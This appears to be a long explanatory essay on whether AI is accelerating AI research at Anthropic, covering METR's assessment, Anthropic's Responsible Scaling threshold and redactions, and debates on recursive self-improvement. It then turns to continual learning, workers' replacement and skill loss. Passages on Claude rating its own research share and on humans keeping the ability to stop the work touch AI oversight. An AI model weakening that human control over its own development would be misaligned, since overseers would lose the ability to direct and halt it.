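METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called this judgement very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

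It reached this figure partly by excluding other explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. But two or three unrelated advances, one after another, could have sustained it for a year.

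Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than the index suggests. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of the model Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that gain.

There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating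 their own speed.

Claims like these are also larger than they sound. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The author thought a gain this large was very unlikely.

The staff and the index could still both be roughly right if they measure different things. Suppose an engineer spends six days of a ten-day research project writing code and four waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes half a day and the project takes four and a half, so the project runs only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. This is one reason s may stop rising, unless AI also shortens the experiments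 or reduces the number needed.

The amount of code written is a similarly flawed measure of productivity. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

### What Claude does without people

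Most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

Anthropic's own measure of automation may be compatible with this, although it seems at first to conflict. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Barrett (2026) noted in *AI is now building its own successor* that this was one of two disclosures by leading AI companies that week about AI's part in building its successors. Claude leads this work under human supervision, and its share may not include the most important parts. Claude also helped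 to assess itself, because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend to forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But early progress may not predict later progress well. If Anthropic hands over the easiest work first, the last quarter will be much harder to automate than the first.

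Other companies have similar plans. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. METR's figures cover only Anthropic, so they can't show how fast OpenAI is progressing.

### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. The first is that overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or that Anthropic expects it to be. The second is that the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other resources. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has planned specific steps for when the threshold is met, to make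 its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

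A few days before METR published its report, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already met the definition.

A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its products are improving ever faster. But it also has a legal reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements in an S-1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the whole industry to slow down while METR was still working at the company, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

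Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR by promising that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) pointed its audience to a TechCrunch article. According to the article's headline, Anthropic "warns that it's very close" to self-building AI, which implies that this has not happened yet.

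### Is it AI or money?

Some researchers at rival companies suspect that spending explains more than METR allows. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, accepts METR's finding about computing power for training. But he points out that Anthropic also needs computing power for inference, which its agents use to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Every leading company has enormously increased its computing power for inference since METR's baseline period.

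Suppose Anthropic runs 10,000 copies of Claude on research and then buys enough chips to run 20,000. Research may go faster even though Claude is no better. In the formula, some of s would then come from spending on chips, and the process would slow down when the money ran out.

The objection is right about what the process depends on, but AI is still a cause. In 2023 Anthropic could have run any number of copies of its chatbot without getting much research done, because the chatbot could only help with short pieces of code. Extra copies are worth buying now because each one can do more. The effects of spending and ability multiply, so it may be impossible to separate their shares. METR's 80 per cent is best read as the share that depends on AI, including the chips that run it.

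Whether the process can sustain itself depends on whether better models bring in enough money to pay for the next increase in chips. If they do, the spending is also part of the loop. If investors are instead paying in the hope of later profits, the spending could stop suddenly for reasons unrelated to research.

### Evidence the public can't see

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can't see the estimates of how much training methods improved, or details of what might hold progress back. METR reported finding no significant limits on data, computing power or new methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind several times as it learned more, and outsiders can't retrace its reasoning.

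McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk that worries METR. This is a reasonable defence of the secrecy, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the result.

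According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without such a conflict had checked that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

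Readers therefore have to rely on METR's care and honesty more than they would with a published experiment. The assessment is still better evidence than anything Anthropic could have said about itself, because METR was free to disagree and did so about the August report. If Anthropic releases the three new models, anyone will be able to test whether they score as far above the old trend as METR says.

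### Whose improvement is it?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At Anthropic it includes Claude, the researchers who choose the goals, the tests used to judge what counts as better and the data centres that run everything. On this view, a company of people and machines is improving one of its products.

He doubts that the machines could do it alone. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at tasks that software can mark, such as coding, but he argues that this doesn't mean they are also getting better at everything else that research requires. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas and reinforce them. Something like this happened on a small scale when a model wrote its own prompts for note-taking and soon produced nearly identical ones.

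Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed, and the researchers rejected their work.

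The experiment covered only two papers, and Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. Even so, the result fits METR's finding that people still direct the most important work. In the ten-day project example, a bad choice of experiment would waste all the time faster coding saved.

Ball makes a related distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make more and stronger iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which Ball says has never happened. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion, since people probably write the specifications for most of the well-specified tasks. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system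 that can develop its successor entirely by itself, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet".

This disagreement predates METR's report. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts expected automation to bring rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers.

Ball's distinction matters a great deal for control, because people who direct the work can also stop it, but much less for speed. The formula with d and s does not depend on who is in charge, so progress could accelerate for years while people made every important decision, provided that each model sped up their work enough. Ball agrees that weak recursion could make progress over the coming year faster than it has ever been. Agents that rewrite their own code are closer to strong recursion than Anthropic is, in that they choose and make the changes themselves,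 but their frozen models and fixed tests limit how much they can improve.

### Generations of models and of people

People also improve from one generation to the next, mainly by recording what they have learned. A student today can learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took centuries to develop, and can then work on problems its inventors never considered. Ball notes that each generation gives the next a stronger base but does not design better brains for its children. Even during the Flynn effect, average test scores rose only slowly.

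Models inherit from their predecessors in a similar way. A developer may train a new model's weights from scratch but keep the code, data, test results and records of failed methods. The developer can also have the old model write exercises for the new one. Because the new model can train on old and new material together, it largely avoids catastrophic forgetting. It may still be worse than its predecessor at some tasks, so the developer has to test for that before release.

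The biggest difference between human and machine intelligence is that a trained model can be copied. A developer can run thousands of copies that all start with the same knowledge and skill, whereas even a physicist's child has to learn physics from scratch. Human culture has also greatly increased what people know without much change in the capacity of a newborn's brain, while successive models can grow in both knowledge and capacity.

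Someone who holds premise 1 could reply that a successor is a different machine. Training a new version of Claude doesn't change the old version's weights, just as a daughter who becomes a better doctor than her mother doesn't make her mother better at medicine. This is true, and it matters in practice to anyone who works with the model. A doctor who makes a mistake on Monday can remember it on Tuesday, but a customer's correction to Claude can reach the weights of the next version only if Anthropic collects it, decides that it is right and trains on it.

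## What learning on the job means for replacing workers

Employees learn from their mistakes at work, while a frozen model can do so only through its notes. Whether this means employers will always need people depends on how much the job demands, how fast new models arrive and how much of the work a newcomer has to learn on the job. Hiring of young workers has slowed in the jobs where AI could do the most, though economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

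### Tasks, jobs and people

A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers and warns the owner when money is running short. If software takes over entering the invoices, she may keep her job and have more time for her other tasks. But if a company employs four bookkeepers and the software saves each of them a quarter of their time, the company could manage with three, even though no machine can do a bookkeeper's whole job.

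*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) discusses David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the software takes over. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay may rise even as their numbers fall. Pay may fall if the software takes over the expert tasks instead.

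The bookkeeper's daughter doesn't love her mother for her work, so a better bookkeeper could not take her mother's place. Pope Leo XIV rules out this kind of replacement, but an employer can agree with him and still buy software to do the mother's job.

### Why Patel still hires editors

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks language models cannot do whole jobs because they cannot learn on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to build tools from language models for his podcast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) He wanted the models to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips to post online, and he rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might also start at five, but would improve with feedback. Patel's human editors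 became very good by noticing small things about his audience and tastes, and he did not have to design a training programme for each part of their work.

Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play from them. He thinks users of language models are stuck with this way of teaching. When he rewrote several of a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next one got better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Session summaries can leave out what matters. Claude Code, a programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement it had made with Patel because its summary had not recorded the reason for it.

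Dwarkesh Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on his podcast that, even without further progress, companies would collect enough data on office work to automate it within five years.

Patel expects machines to learn on the job eventually, and in 2025 he gave even odds that they would do it as well as people by 2032.

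### Skills that belong to one workplace

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker made a distinction that helps to explain which parts of a job are hard for a model. General training makes a worker more productive at many firms, while specific training does so only at the firm that provides it. An employee might learn to use a spreadsheet, which is a general skill, and also learn that the firm's largest customer pays late every December but always pays, which is specific knowledge. If an employee with a lot of specific skill leaves, both sides lose, because the firm has to train someone else and the employee's knowledge is worth little elsewhere. A developer that sells one model to thousands of firms can teach it general skills, but usually knows nothing about that customer.

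The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers slightly left and recovers, but few cyclists could state the rule, and hearing it wouldn't help a beginner much.

Some firm-specific knowledge can be written down. The owner can record the fact about the December payment in a memory file, where a frozen model can read it. A network can also learn some tacit knowledge from examples, as it does when it learns to recognize faces. The hardest skills for a model are both tacit and specific to one workplace, such as judging which joke a particular podcast's audience will enjoy. Nobody can write these skills down, and one workplace may not produce enough examples to train a network.

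Patel relied more on firm-specific skill in a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image recognition was a textbook problem and that engineers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the difficulty. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task will be different again, so building a training system for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn each one from a short explanation.

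Patel also noted that developers pay to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets, and argued that this would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. One reply is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

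In June he had expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could learn continually. By December he expected gradual progress, with rival companies soon copying each advance, and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### Replies to Patel

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that models could transform the economy without learning this way. Employers would gradually rebuild their work around what models do well, instead of giving up because a model doesn't fit a role designed for a person. In the biologist's case, laboratories could agree to prepare their slides the same way, so one trained model would serve them all. Much of the job's specific skill would then be unnecessary, and no model would have to learn it.

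Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the saxophone comparison in a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's transcript problem, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. He thought the main obstacle to models doing most useful tasks in 2025 was limited ability rather than a failure to learn on the job.

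Later events give Greenblatt some support. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads part of its AI research, even with frozen weights. That work must require much knowledge specific to Anthropic. But Anthropic is an unusual employer because it can train the next version of Claude on what its own work requires. An accounting firm can't do that, and Patel's argument is mainly about such firms.

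### A newcomer against a model

How a worker compares with a model depends heavily on where each starts and how much each improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single score could measure performance in a certain job. A new hire starts at 50 and gains 5 points a month until she reaches 110, where she stays. One model stays at 80. Another also starts at 80 but gains 10 points every four months, when its developer issues a new release.

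| Month | New hire | Fixed model | Model with new releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 11 | 105 | 80 | 100 |
| 12 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| 16 | 110 | 80 | 120 |

The hire catches up with the fixed model in month 6 and then stays ahead of it. She leads the model with new releases only between months 10 and 12. The release in month 12 matches her, and the one in month 16 passes her for good, even though no model in this example learned anything on the job.

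Small changes to the assumptions give very different results. If each release adds only 5 points, the hire overtakes the model after month 7 and leads until month 24, except for a moment in month 8 when they are level. If the releases improve only general skills, and scoring above 90 requires knowing this particular workplace, she moves ahead after month 8 and stays there. Patel in effect argues that many jobs are like this.

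Now suppose the job requires only 70, and the employer gains nothing from better work. Both models can do it on the first day, while the hire needs four months to become good enough. By the end of the year she is 40 points above the requirement and far better than the fixed model, but the employer will still choose whichever costs less. In this case, the argument that machines cannot replace people because machines are fixed fails, even though both of its premises are true. If the job requires 100, the model with new releases qualifies in month 8 and the hire in month 10, while the fixed model never does.

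The benefit of hiring someone who learns also depends on how long she stays. The hire's score averages 80 over her first year, the same as the fixed model's, and 95 over two years. If staff usually leave after a year, the employer gets no more work from a succession of hires than from the fixed model, even though each hire learns.

An employer who compares only today's scores will choose either model over the newcomer and keep the experienced worker who already scores 110. That is reasonable for one employer, but if all employers do it, nobody will be ready to take over when the experienced workers retire.

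### One lesson for every copy

The example compares one person with one model, but a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. Suppose a retailer changes its refund rules and 1,000 employees each need half an hour of training. That takes 500 paid hours, and anyone who joins later needs the same half hour. If copies of a model answer customers instead, one line added to their shared notes can reach all of them by the next conversation. A developer could also give every copy a practised skill by training one set of weights and distributing it.

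Patel thinks models that learn on the job will be far more powerful than people who do, because copies could do different jobs and pool what they learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents might work at individual jobs and send their experience back to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

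A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that pooling experience across copies of a model could make up for slow learning. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, 10,000 copies collecting experience at once could still learn it ten times as fast as one person. The co-author added that pooling won't help much with rare events such as wars, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight in 1,000 different ones.

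The arithmetic also depends on every copy learning something new, which Patel doubts. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal from their clients, but he expects the next 1,000 to add less and the millionth to notice very little that the others had missed.

Privacy also limits the pooling of lessons between firms. A network can memorise parts of its training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to reproduce people's names and telephone numbers. If a model trained on one law firm's files and then worked for a rival, it might reveal a client's secrets. A firm can avoid this by keeping its lessons in notes or weights that only its own copies of the model use, but then other firms' copies learn nothing from them. Firms lose little this way when the skill is specific to one firm, since knowing that a certain customer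 pays late in December is of no use to the others. They lose more when private records contain a general lesson, such as how to recognise a new kind of fraud.

Mistakes also spread to every copy. One employee who wrongly believes that refunds don't require a receipt loses one shop some money, but if the belief gets into the copies' shared notes, every shop loses money. The retailer could have someone check each lesson before sharing it, though that would take time. It may also be hard to find the source of an error. Bing Liu, the continual-learning researcher, told Transformer that when several learning systems run in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

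### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing newcomers while experienced workers stay ahead, employment should fall mainly among the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample follows the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

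They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment grew by about 4 per cent.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If both had started at the same level, employment would have ended about 19 per cent lower in the exposed jobs than in the others. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent.

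Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers already in those jobs did not become more likely to lose or leave them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson explains the age difference in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Language models learn from written material, which is also where new graduates get much of their knowledge. Experienced workers have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured an occupation's reliance on written knowledge mainly by the formal education it requires, and its reliance on tacit knowledge mainly by the experience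 and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The first result was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, but the second held up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures do not establish that AI caused the decline. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs for young workers shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI has hurt them by supplying what colleges teach. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind that in the least exposed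 by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in a large national government survey, and the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance.

The timing is also disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and finds that graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to get jobs in exposed occupations, but that the deterioration began months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic and had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. A return to normal would explain the decline up to that point, but not the further decline over the next three and a half years.

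### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that earlier studies may have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared more and less exposed occupations before and after the spread of each technology.

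When AI and remote work were analysed separately, a large increase in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

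Lambert and Schindler explain this with a model in which a firm hires juniors partly as an investment. In slightly simplified notation, a junior's value to the firm is

V_J = (p + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

Here p is what a junior brings in each year, minus the junior's pay and the cost of senior staff's time. V_S is the value of a senior worker, and λ is the rate at which juniors learn enough to become seniors. The firm discounts future profits at the rate r, and juniors leave at the rate δ.

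Suppose a junior loses the firm $10,000 a year, a senior is worth $100,000, λ is 0.5, and r + δ is 0.25. The junior is then worth (−10,000 + 50,000)/0.75, or about $53,000. If remote work slows learning and λ falls to 0.25, the value drops to $30,000. If AI instead takes over the simple work juniors used to do, and each junior now loses the firm $30,000 a year, the value drops to about $27,000. Either change would make firms hire fewer juniors, and you couldn't tell from hiring records alone which one had happened.

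The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earned less, but he found no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). The Harvard economist David Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work and AI may be connected, because remote work put routine office tasks into a digital form that machines can handle.

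Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanation on their own data. After they accounted for remote work, the gap for young workers was still about 15 points, and it appeared even in jobs that people cannot do from home. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure. The two teams' results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job seniority. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out a strong effect of AI and cover only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

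### The graduates of 2026

A later paper, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. It looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

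Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence of a link between unemployment that summer and occupations that allow remote work.

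These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll figures. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted as unemployed, yet she is missing from software companies' payrolls. The survey also has small samples for narrow groups, so it could miss a moderate effect, but its results make a sudden collapse in graduates' employment unlikely.

None of this research isolates the ability to learn as the reason anyone kept or lost a job. Researchers compared occupations by how much of the work AI could do, or by how easily people could work from home, and did not measure how fast workers or models improved. A better test would give similar offices the same model, let it retain what it learned in only some of them, and see whether those offices then hired fewer people than the rest.

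If AI did cause the gap in the payroll data, the workers' ages are hard to reconcile with the claim that growth protects people. A 23-year-old has more to learn than a 45-year-old and more time to learn it, but the younger workers fared worse. Employers would seem to be paying for experience that people already have and to be less willing to wait for it to develop.

### When AI does the practice

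People who do get hired may also learn less if AI does the work they would have learned from. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students practised problems and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that had the correct solutions and teachers' advice, and was set up to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes.

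With the ordinary chatbot, students scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Many of them had asked the chatbot for the answers. With the tutoring version, students scored 127 per cent higher in practice than those without AI and about the same on the exam. The experiment covered a few sessions at one school. GPT-4 often got these problems wrong, so a more accurate model might have done less harm, though it might also have made copying more tempting.

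Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar experiment with programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, although participants chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious may have asked for explanations. The sample was small, and an immediate quiz can't measure what anyone would know after a year on the job. The research came from Anthropic, which sells programming assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

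Other studies agree that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last stage, but people who were struggling may also have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace their practice generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite student competitions. Such competitions may select people who use AI to practise more effectively. The study did not assign anyone to use AI, so it can't establish what caused these differences.

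Experienced workers may also lose skill they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without AI.

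The doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting, but nobody assigned patients or doctors to conditions at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Critics also noted that the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The study was too short to show whether their skill would have kept falling, or how quickly it would have returned without AI.

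*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that this evidence does not prove that AI is eroding skills across the economy. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups over short periods. Companies' records of AI use cover millions of people but contain little about what they can do without it. An employer could narrow this gap by regularly giving junior staff some work without AI and seeing whether they improve. In the invented example, the new hire gains 5 points a month because she does the work herself. If she hands most of it to the model, her output may look like the work of someone who scores 90 while her own score stays near 50.
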